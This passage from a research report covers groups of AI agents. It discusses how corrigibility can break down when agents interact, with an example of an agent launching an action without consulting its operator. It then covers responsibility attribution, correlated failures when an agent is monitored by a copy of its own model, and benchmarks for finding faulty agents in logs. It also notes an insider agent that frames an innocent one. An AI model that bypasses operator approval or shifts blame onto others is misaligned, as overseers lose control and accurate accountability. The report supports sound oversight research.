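They also identify a case in which corrigibility carries over from the individual agents to the group. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the second agent's action adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options and cannot change which is best. This holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from additivity can break it. For example, an agent that expects a gain of 0.4 from its own campaign will ask before launching it. If the other agent has already launched a campaign and running both brings a bonus of 0.15, the expected gain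 rises to 0.55, which is above the limit, and the agent launches without asking.

An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Agrawal and colleagues give each system 6 points if both consult their governments and 3 if both act immediately. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both outcomes are stable. To predict which one will occur, someone who knew each system's preferences exactly would still need to know what each expected of the other.

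These results concern idealised agents that know each other's beliefs, choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models. The trouble arises because the agents can override the off switch, so an operator who made that impossible would prevent it.

### The case against aligning agents one at a time

Developers usually try to align AI models (make them act in accordance with human values) one at a time. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that this is necessary but not enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a catch. They then ask how many boats will turn back next time.

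They give two reasons why good agents may not be enough. A collection of aligned agents is not necessarily an aligned group, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. Results from Spera and from Agrawal and colleagues support the first reason, and the boats illustrate the second. Whether the other ninety captains follow the ten depends on how many boats each must first see ignore the warning. If one captain needs to see ten, another eleven, and so on, eventually the whole fleet will ignore it. If even the least cautious of the ninety needs to see twelve, only the original ten will ignore it.

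Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as in the agents themselves. Their essay offers an argument and an analogy, but no data. It also arguably overstates how lawless the agents' world is. They describe waters without fines or reputations, whereas the companies that run agents can be fined and can lose customers. However, a fine would deter the ten boats only if someone could identify them.

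### Predicting many runs instead of one

The pattern over many outcomes may be regular even when nobody can predict a single one. Suppose that each of the 100 people in Granovetter's square has a threshold picked at random from 0 to 99. Nobody riots in about 37% of such crowds, fewer than ten people riot in about 76% (including that 37%), and everyone riots in about 2.7%. An insurer who covered a thousand separate squares could plan for about 27 full riots without knowing which squares would have them.

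Group size helped predict success in Riedl's guessing game. In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 would be about 63% lower than for a group of three.

Averages are less useful when the cases are not independent. If the same AI model runs in all thousand squares, one update could shift every threshold at once. Averages are also of little use to someone who runs only one system, such as a power grid, where a single bad outcome would be unacceptable.

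Simulation can help with a single system. A planner with Granovetter's original list could raise each threshold by one in turn and rerun the cascade. A hundred short runs would show whose thresholds mattered most. Ashery and colleagues found their groups' tipping points by similar trials, but the tipping points varied so widely between models that an operator who changes the model needs to repeat the trials. A simulation also covers only the conditions someone thought to include.

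### A guarantee that does not assume independent failures

Engineers often estimate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and a second agent that checks it also fails on 10%, multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance that both fail. This is correct only if the failures are independent, but two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

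*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same tasks. A behavioural contract is a list of conditions that an agent must meet, such as a spending limit. In the main part of an experiment with 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program, not an AI judge, decided whether each had kept its contract. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks, that overlap would make both fail on about 9.5%, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent, so using the second agent to check the first would add almost nothing.

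Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference. This supports Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a different model, but gives less support to the idea that the monitor should also come from a different company.

Instead of assuming that failures are independent, one can assume nothing about how they overlap and calculate the worst case. If a system has three stages that must all work, and each fails on 10% of tasks, the worst case is that the failures never coincide and the system works on only 70% of tasks. This minimum holds however the failures overlap, but it is often too low to be useful. For four stages that each work on 75% of tasks, it is zero.

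Bhardwaj and colleagues improve the bound by measuring how often components succeed or fail together. Suppose each pair of the three stages fails together on 9% of tasks. The failures then overlap so much that the system must work on at least 88% of tasks. In practice, the researchers put a margin of error around each measurement and calculate the lowest system reliability that any pattern of failures within those margins would produce. On data from a four-stage system, increasing the number of measured quantities from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%.

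A common shortcut is to fit a standard statistical model of how failures overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can become more misleading as data accumulate. If the model has the wrong form, more data narrow the margin of error around the wrong value, and the user cannot tell from the result that it is wrong.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own certificate assumes nothing about how failures overlap, but its margins of error do assume that the measured tasks are independent trials and represent future use. When the researchers allowed for more dependence between tasks than they had observed, the guaranteed minimum moved by at most 2.69 percentage points. A larger change, such as a new model or an attacker who chooses unusual tasks, would require new measurements. The certificate also requires running the components together, so it does not predict the behaviour of the whole from parts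 tested separately.

The certificate also covers only the failures that the contracts describe. In the leaked file example, one agent could keep a contract about reading files and the other a contract about sending messages, and the file could still leak. To catch the leak, someone would have to think of that combination beforehand and write a condition for the pair.

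## How can causal responsibility be divided among components?

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to work out how much each component contributed to a system's failure. These methods can give different results even when the failure is very simple and every fact about it is known.

In a small hypothetical version of the flooded job queue in Anthropic's experiments, a service fails when it receives four or more requests at once. Five agents, A to E, each send one request at the same time, so it fails. The example assumes that investigators know exactly which agent sent each request, although real logs do not always show this.

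### Five agents with one request each

The but-for test counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If A had sent nothing, the service would still have received four requests and failed. The same is true of the other four agents, so no single agent is a but-for cause, even though their requests alone brought the service down. Any two agents together pass the test, because without their two requests only three would have arrived.

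The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which handles such cases better. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The requests from A, B, C and D are enough to bring down the service, but the requests from B, C and D alone are not, so A's request is a cause. Each of the other four agents' requests also belongs to such a set of four, so all five requests are causes.

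The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation gives the same answer. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains that an investigator may imagine some other change before applying the but-for test, as long as that change would not prevent the outcome by itself. Suppose E had sent nothing. The four remaining requests would still make the service fail, but if A's request were also removed, the service would survive. A is therefore a cause, and so is each of the others.

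Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that agent decisive. For A, one change is enough, so its degree is 1/2, and so is everyone else's. An agent that is already decisive has a degree of 1, and one that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the paper's example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner would have had a degree of 1.

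The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint gain. To apply it here, we suppose that the agents send their requests one at a time in a random order, and assign the whole failure to the agent whose request brings the total to four. Each agent sends one request, so that is always the fourth agent. A comes fourth in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its share is 24/120, or 1/5. The others have the same share.

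### One agent with two requests

Suppose that a heavy sender makes two requests and three light senders make one each, so the total is still five. Without the heavy sender, only three requests would have arrived, which is too few to produce the outcome. The heavy sender is therefore a but-for cause and has a degree of 1. Without one of the light senders, four requests would have arrived, which is still enough. A light sender becomes decisive if another light sender drops out first, so each has a degree of 1/2.

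The heavy sender's Shapley value is the fraction of possible orders in which it is decisive. If it comes first or second, its two requests bring the total to at most three. If it comes third, it raises the total from two to four, and if it comes last, from three to five. It is decisive in two of the four equally likely positions, so its share is 1/2. The three light senders divide the other half equally, with 1/6 each.

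| Method | Each of five equal senders | Heavy sender | Each light sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| NESS test | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The degrees add up to 2.5 in both cases. They need not add up to one, because each degree measures how close one agent was to being decisive, and the same imagined change can count towards several agents' degrees. The Shapley value, by contrast, assigns the failure in each order to exactly one agent, so the agents' shares add up to one in every order and also when averaged over all orders.

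Shares that add up to one are convenient for dividing a bill, but they can hide whether anyone could have prevented the outcome alone. In the German petrol markets with two stations, where margins rose only if both used pricing software, each station has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. If one station's purchase had been enough to raise margins and both had bought the software, neither could have prevented the increase alone, so each station's degree would fall to 1/2. The Shapley values would not change.

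Degrees also fall as more agents do the same thing. If ten agents had sent one request each, any one would be decisive only after six others dropped out, so each would have a degree of 1/7, although it did the same as A. The measure is crude in another way. Halpern describes two voters who back the same candidate, one with a block of eight votes and the other with three. If the larger block can be split, the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, because a 4–4 split would make its votes decisive. Its degree would still be 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger block had 1,000. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and suggests alternatives, such as using the share of the other voter's options that would make the smaller voter decisive. In the first case that gives 3/8, because three of the eight other ways to cast the larger block would do this.

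### What the causal model includes

Except for a plain but-for judgement about a single act, all these methods need an explicit causal model, which lists the relevant events and how each depends on the others. Such a model can easily leave out timing. Suppose four requests bring down the service at noon and a fifth arrives a second later. The fifth did not contribute to the failure, but it would have brought down the service if one of the first four had been missing, so none of those four is a but-for cause.

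The NESS test also has trouble here, because the late request and any three of the others look like a sufficient set. Halpern illustrates the problem with a murder in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, but the poison did not kill her. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient", so it is unclear why that condition belongs in the set, or which others do.

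If the model records whether each request reached a working service, the definition of actual causation can give the intuitive answer that the first four requests are causes and the fifth is not. Each of the four has a degree of responsibility of 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator is allowed to consider a case in which the fifth request was sent to a working service but never reached it.

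Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply degrees of responsibility to systems of language-model agents and robots. They handle late requests in a separate first step, which removes any command whose effect never reached the outcome. They also prove that their method identifies the same causes as the NESS test in models where more harmful acts can never make the harm less likely.

### What the agents would have done instead

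To remove an agent's act, an investigator has to assume what the agent would have done instead. The calculations so far assumed that each agent would have sent nothing. But perhaps the heavy sender was entitled to one request and should only have left out the second. In that case four requests would still have arrived, so the heavy sender is no longer a but-for cause. Its degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 and its Shapley value from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as for each light sender.

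Halpern discusses a similar case of Wright's, in which one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. Whether the second defendant is a cause depends on what kind of control the first had. If the first had only an on-off switch, the second is not a cause. If the first could have released 4 units instead, the second is a cause, because its 13 units would then have made the difference.

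Investigators also need to assume something about what the other agents would have done. The but-for test holds their actions fixed. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an option that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. None of the five equal senders had such an option, since the other four could bring down the service without it. The heavy sender did, because the light senders can make only three requests between them, too few to bring it down. If there had been only four agents with one request each, every agent would have had such an option.

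Jiang and Naumov call the first result a responsibility gap, and the last, where several agents are responsible at once, diffusion of responsibility. Having agents decide in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, can sometimes close a gap. In one of their examples, a dance team needs a woman and a man in the same colour, but its one woman and two men all choose different colours. If they choose at the same time, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can guarantee one, and she alone is responsible when the team fails. Taking turns would not help the five senders, because if one agent held back, the other four would still have sent a request or be able to send one.

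### Who counts as a component

The five equal senders above could be the result of splitting the heavy sender in two, since the service receives the same five requests in both cases. The split would lower the owner's combined Shapley share from 1/2 to 2/5 and raise each other agent's share from 1/6 to 1/5. Under the but-for test, the heavy sender would be the only cause before the split, but neither of the owner's two agents would be a cause after it.

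Splitting can also increase an owner's share. Suppose just two agents, with different owners, send two requests each. Both agents are needed for a failure, so each has a share of 1/2. If one owner replaces its agent with two that send one request each, all three agents are needed and each has a share of 1/3. That owner's total share rises to 2/3, and the other owner's falls to 1/3 even though its agent behaves as before.

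Grouping acts by who performed them prevents part of this problem. Du and Chen merge an agent's messages when they calculate its degree, so it cannot lower its degree by spreading one act over several messages. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts an agent-level measure that divides the number of an agent's own acts in a cause by the total number of changes. If one agent made two of the five requests, removing both would save the service, so its degree is 2/2, or 1, as before. But two agents that belong to one company still count separately unless the investigator decides to group them.

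The list of components can also leave someone out. Suppose the service's operator could have set a limit that turned away excess requests, but did not. If the list includes the operator, a failure requires both the missing limit and four requests. The operator is then the only but-for cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each of the five equal senders still has a degree of 1/2.

The operator's Shapley value is 1/3, because it is decisive whenever it comes fifth or sixth in a random order of the six. Each agent's share falls from 1/5 to 2/15.

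Counting omissions as causes is difficult because countless people failed to prevent any given event. Halpern asks whether, if one doctor's failure to treat a patient can be a cause, the same must be true of 99 other doctors who did not treat him either. One answer is to compare what happened only with situations that are at least as normal. Limiting the load on a service is normal for its operator but not for a passer-by, so only the operator's failure to do so can count as a cause. The causal calculation then depends partly on standards of conduct, because they help determine what is normal.

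### When agents react to one another

The five senders acted simultaneously, but most agents respond to what has already happened, so removing an early act may change later ones. Suppose that only four agents each send a request, so every one of them is decisive. If one of them would have tried again a moment later had it not sent its request at noon, the service would still have failed without the noon request, and that request is no longer a but-for cause.

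Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss the same structure in a story about an assassin who would have poisoned the victim's water later if it were not already poisoned. They point out that persistence lowers the usual degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, while one who would have kept trying has a degree of 1/2, because an investigator must imagine one more change. This plainly gives the persistent agent the wrong incentive. They fix it by not counting an agent's own further attempts among the other changes, which gives a degree of 1 in both cases.

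Triantafyllou and colleagues give another example, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the latest version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that considers what each agent knew when it acted, and under it the bodyguard is not a cause. When they corrected for this and a related problem in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

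An agent can exploit such dependence to make another agent look responsible. Du and Chen describe an insider that issues a harmful command only if an innocent agent has sent a message. Suppose that, in the earlier example of five equal senders, E sends its request only because D has sent one. Without D's request, E's would not have arrived either, and the service would have survived the other three. D is now a but-for cause with a degree of 1, while E, which planned this, has a degree of only 1/2. Du and Chen therefore do not treat a high degree as proof of guilt, and also require evidence that the agent broke a rule that applied to it.

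### Blaming a policy for poor results

Sometimes the problem is a pattern of poor performance rather than a single event. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares a team's expected result with the best it could have achieved, then divides the difference among its members. The baseline is therefore ideal conduct, which is a more demanding standard than sending nothing.

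Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several rules for dividing the difference. The simplest assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone. For the five equal senders, that blame is zero if sending nothing involves no loss, because no agent could have saved the service alone. Another rule, the Banzhaf index, measures how often an agent would be decisive across all possible groups of the other agents. Each sender is decisive in 4 of the 16 groups and gets 1/4, so the total blame for one failure is 5/4. They call this over-blaming.

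Shapley values always add up to the right total, but an agent's share of the blame can rise when it does better. Suppose two agents complete ten jobs an hour if both use a new message format, one if both use the old format, and none if their formats differ. The second agent uses the old format. If the first uses the new one, they complete no jobs, and the first agent's share of the ten missing jobs is 0.5 jobs, while the second's is 9.5. If the first agent switches to the old format, the pair completes one job an hour, but the first agent's share of the blame rises to 4.5.

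The rise makes some sense, because the first agent has given up the only choice that could have led to ten jobs. But an agent trained to minimise its blame would keep using the new format and get nothing done. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids such incentives but leaves some of the lost performance unassigned.

### Uncertain outcomes and blame for a group

An agent often does not know how many others will act. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before acting. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that two, three or four other agents will send a request. With two others, the service keeps running and A's degree of responsibility is 0. With three it is 1, and with four it is 1/2. A's degree of blame is the average, 1/2. An investigator may also use the beliefs A should have had. If the service's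 documentation included a warning that requests usually arrive in groups of four, A's degree of blame would be higher.

This definition, like later ones based on what a single agent could have changed, can leave a whole group nearly blameless. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and thinks restraint would be useless, so they all overfish and the fish die. Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, each fisherman is hardly to blame, because each correctly believed that acting differently would change nothing.

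Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group instead. They ask how much the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordination would have been costly:

group blameworthiness = reduction in risk × (N − extra cost)/N

N is a number larger than any possible cost, and a larger N makes costs matter less. Suppose that a shared timetable would have cut the five senders' risk of bringing down the service from 90% to 10%, at a cost of 25, and that N is 100. The group's blameworthiness is the reduction in risk, 0.8, multiplied by (100 − 25)/100, which gives 0.6. If the senders had no way to communicate, coordination might have cost almost 100, and the group's blameworthiness would have been close to zero.

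Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. The five senders are alike, so each gets 0.12. In general, the result depends on whose beliefs and costs the investigator uses. In their example of a seven-person committee that rejects a useful bill, one member puts the cost of changing her vote at 2,000, and her blameworthiness is 0.073. Another member has the same beliefs but puts that cost at 500, and her blameworthiness is 0.120. Since each figure rests on a different member's view, the figures need not add up to a single total. The method also allows each agent only one action, so it does not cover agents that react to each other over time.

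*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) covers repeated actions with uncertain results, but its main example is simpler. Two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so they would still have had a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) of crashing.

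To calculate the Shapley values, Mu and Najib keep some cars' actual behaviour and assume that the others do their best to avoid a crash. The probability of a crash is then 0.12 if both do their best, 0.6 if only the first car keeps its actual behaviour, 0.2 if only the second does, and 1 if both do. Averaged over the two possible orders, the shares are:

- first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
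- second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The cars' shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. No one is assigned the remaining 0.12, because it was due to the ice.

The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. This is reasonable if the difference was outside anyone's control, but it can also give a car a smaller share because its equipment was poor. If worn tyres had given the first car the same 60% chance of failing to stop as the second, each car's share would have been 0.32, half the first car's original share. The calculation would reflect the choice to neglect the tyres only if whoever made it were included as a component.

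### The cost of exact answers

The Shapley value depends on what every possible group of agents would have produced. Five agents form 32 groups, counting the empty one, but 30 agents form more than a billion. For the overloaded service, each group's outcome is just a sum. When agents run on language models, finding an outcome may require running the whole system again without some of them.

Actual causation is also hard to compute. Chockler and Halpern report that deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete, even if every event in the model either happens or does not. So in the worst case, the running time of every known method grows roughly exponentially with the size of the model. The problem is harder still if events can take more than two values.

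A common shortcut for the Shapley value is to sample random orders instead of trying them all. With 1,000 orders, an estimate of a share of 1/5 is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) estimates degrees of responsibility with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sets of changed actions and spends more effort on the promising ones. In three card games, this search almost always came closer to the exact degrees than simpler searches did.

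Where chance influenced the agents' decisions, Triantafyllou and Radanovic average over the chance events that could have produced the agents' actions. If the records leave too many possibilities open, the answer may be inaccurate even with unlimited computing power. With language models, a rerun without A's message may differ because the message is missing or because B happened to choose other words. Du and Chen can check a cause exactly only when they can reproduce the original run. Otherwise, they repeat the altered run many times and report a margin of error.

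Another approach avoids rerunning the system. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to trace which statements in the final answer came from which earlier statements, then calculates Shapley values from that map. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer calls to the model than testing every group of agents, and it ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.814, where 1 would be identical).

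This saving changes what is measured. The map shows whose content ended up in the answer, which does not always show what would have happened without a given agent. Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but whose failure did a lot of damage. One such agent could be a reviewer that approves most work but occasionally stops a serious mistake. Jiang and colleagues also do not claim that there is a single correct map, since the map depends on the language model's judgement.

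### Why there is no single true share

The best argument for dividing responsibility by the Shapley value is a proof that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, which Friedenberg and Halpern state for blame. The shares must add up to the group's total, an agent's name must not affect its share, and an agent that adds more to every group's blameworthiness in one situation than in another must not receive a smaller share in the first. Together, these conditions determine each agent's share once an investigator has decided how blameworthy each possible group is.

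The proof does not show that the conditions are right. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who argued that some collective responsibility cannot be divided at all. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that Cooper would reject the condition that the shares must add up to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues give a reason to want a different condition: an agent should never receive more blame for improving the result. The Shapley value violates this condition.

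Which method to use therefore depends partly on the purpose. An engineer who wants to prevent another failure needs to know which single change would have prevented this one, and for the five equal senders that is a change to the operator's limit. Someone dividing a repair bill needs shares that add up to the whole, although courts have their own rules for apportioning losses. An investigator who reports that agent A was 20% responsible should also state which components were in the calculation and the assumptions about what they would otherwise have done. Including the operator, for example, reduces A's share to about 13%.

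## Can the agent at fault be found from the logs?

The calculations for the five senders started from a complete list of who had sent what. An engineer who wants to know what to repair after agents return a wrong answer has only a trace, an ordered record of the system's inputs, messages, actions and results. Failure attribution means using the trace to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, where the run went wrong. Some traces have more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried using language models to read them.

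In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task in its usual form, which is to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents, each labelled by experts with an agent and a step. The experts applied this but-for test by reading the logs, without correcting the step and running the system again. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

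Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using models to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The tests included GPT-4o and two models built for longer reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek R1, and none was accurate enough for practical use.

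Scoring a method on whether it names the right agent can make it look better than it is, because there are only a few agents to choose from and each takes many steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the logs from Who&When's hand-built systems, but the right step in only 6.9%. In over half of those logs, it named the right agent but the wrong step. An engineer who relied on those answers might rewrite an instruction that had worked well.

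### What an incomplete log hides

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it was given to read. If an agent reports a wrong date, the log may not show whether the agent misread a correct document or accurately copied a faulty one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When failures from outputs alone.

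The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failures from three systems. In Captain-Agent, a controller assembles a team for each task. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and editing modules count as separate components. The traces include the full input to every step, tool results, and the system's prompts and code.

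With all this available, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. It also knew the correct answer to the task or, for software, whether the tests had passed. Without that knowledge, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the trace:

| What GPT-4o could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
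| No description of the task, agents and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to individual steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Hiding information hurt the search for the faulty step more than the search for the faulty agent. In Magentic-One, the model found 52% of the errors in the latest third but only 8% of those in the earliest third, perhaps because a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until other agents have built on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the stronger models, while the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse.

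Even with the full trace, GPT-4o missed the decisive step in about seven out of ten runs where experts had agreed on one. If an investigator doesn't find a decisive step, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### Testing a suspicion by running the system again

Chen and colleagues also let the model check its guesses. It proposed up to three mistakes, and the experimenters re-ran the system up to each one. They changed the input at that step to steer the agent away from the mistake, then observed the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures. Accuracy in identifying the agent at fault hardly changed.

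This is weaker than a full counterfactual test, because the re-runs ended before anyone could see whether the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stopped early because they had found that many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not save the run. For those failures, it is doubtful that any single step was decisive in Zhang and colleagues' sense, although the dataset lists one.

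Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They propose restoring the system to the moment before the suspected cause, changing only that cause, and letting the system continue. But they found that a restored system may not behave like the original.

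In one experiment, a fixed program replaced the language model and used tools that sometimes failed at random. The researchers saved the system in 24 different states, then restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

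An engineer who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was faithful. Checking the final scores would not have exposed the problem either, because they were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such differences would affect agents that run on language models.

### When a checker misses the error

The right answer in these benchmarks also depends on the rule for choosing between mistakes. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, so an error is not yet decisive if a later component has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, they assign the failure to the verifier. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the failure would usually be assigned to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting that step would have saved the run.

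The two definitions lead to different answers from the same facts, and no further fact about the run would settle which is better. Failure is strictly inevitable only once the answer has left the system, because a later agent could still notice the error by luck. The verifier's step is special because somebody gave the verifier a duty to check, so the rule is a judgement about roles. Similarly, in Halpern's example of the doctors, a failure to act counts as a cause only where acting would have been normal.

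The rule makes sense for repairs, because agents will keep making some mistakes and a better verifier may catch many of them. It is less convincing as a rule about blame, because it excuses an agent that invents facts whenever another agent is supposed to check its work. A company could also move the blame onto a human reviewer by adding one to the process, even if the reviewer had no time to check anything properly.

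In an invented example, an office manager asks four agents for the current cost of 30 chairs. The chairs cost £90 each, so the right answer is £2,700.

1. The planner asks the researcher to find the price of the chair.
2. The researcher finds a page from last year and reports £80.
3. The calculator multiplies £80 by 30 and reports £2,400.
4. The checker confirms the multiplication and approves the answer.
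5. The planner sends £2,400 to the manager.

One analyst chooses step 2, because the researcher used an out-of-date page and every later step was correct given the information available. Another chooses step 4, because a checker that opened the page would have seen the date. Rerunning the system would not settle the disagreement, since correcting either step alone would have produced the right answer. A third analyst might choose step 1, because the planner should have asked for the current price.

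A fuller log could help by showing the checker's instructions. If the checker was told to check the arithmetic, it did its job, and the second analyst would probably switch to step 2. If it was told to confirm the date of every source, the first analyst might accept step 4. But if it was told only to "check the answer", the analysts could still disagree about what a checker ought to do, even with a complete record.

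### How often experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured such disagreement. Its dataset, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs of Captain-Agent and Magentic-One working on tasks from the two collections that Chen and colleagues used for those systems. Three experts each read every log. They could mark any number of steps as causes of the failure, and for each one they explained what the agent should have done instead.

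All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The disagreement rate varied between pairs of experts and reached about 60%. In one illustration, an analyst considers it a mistake for the agents to write code before searching the web, while another finds it acceptable.

In and colleagues conclude that more than one attribution can be right, and that models have scored badly mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one. They ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B three times each, ranked the steps by how often each model named them, and compared these rankings with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short Captain-Agent logs and 0.44 on the longer Magentic-One logs, while random rankings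 scored 0.31 and 0.13 respectively.

The models clearly did better than chance. But this score gives partial credit, so it cannot be compared with the percentage of steps that a model identifies exactly. It also does not show that the models had been good at attribution all along.

Chen and colleagues blame much of the ambiguity on missing records. When they restored the missing inputs for one Who&When failure, the cause became much clearer. Their three annotators also agreed fairly well before discussing the cases, scoring 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed.

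These figures cannot be compared directly with MP-Bench's 60%. A score of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the labels matched. Chen and colleagues' annotators also had to choose one step per failure, while MP-Bench's experts could mark as many as they liked. An expert who marked every slip would therefore often disagree with one who marked only serious errors, even if both agreed on the worst error. MP-Bench's experts were also deliberately given no guidance on which strategies were acceptable, whereas Chen and colleagues' annotators shared a definition that included the rule about verifiers.

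Some of the higher agreement in TraceElephant probably comes from that shared rule rather than from the fuller records. To separate the two effects, the same experts would have to label the same runs with and without the inputs, and neither team tried this. GPT-4o became less accurate when Chen and colleagues hid inputs from it, but that result does not separate the effects either, because it measures how well a model matches labels made by people who could see the inputs.

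I think both claims are partly right. Fuller records can show what an agent knew and what its instructions were, but not always what it should have done. The amount of disagreement also depends on the task. On a similar scale, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 for failures in customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for failures in software repairs, which averaged 120. This may be partly because the customer-service runs were shorter, and partly because customer-service agents usually have a written policy to follow, while most software faults have several acceptable fixes.

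### Newer models and planted errors

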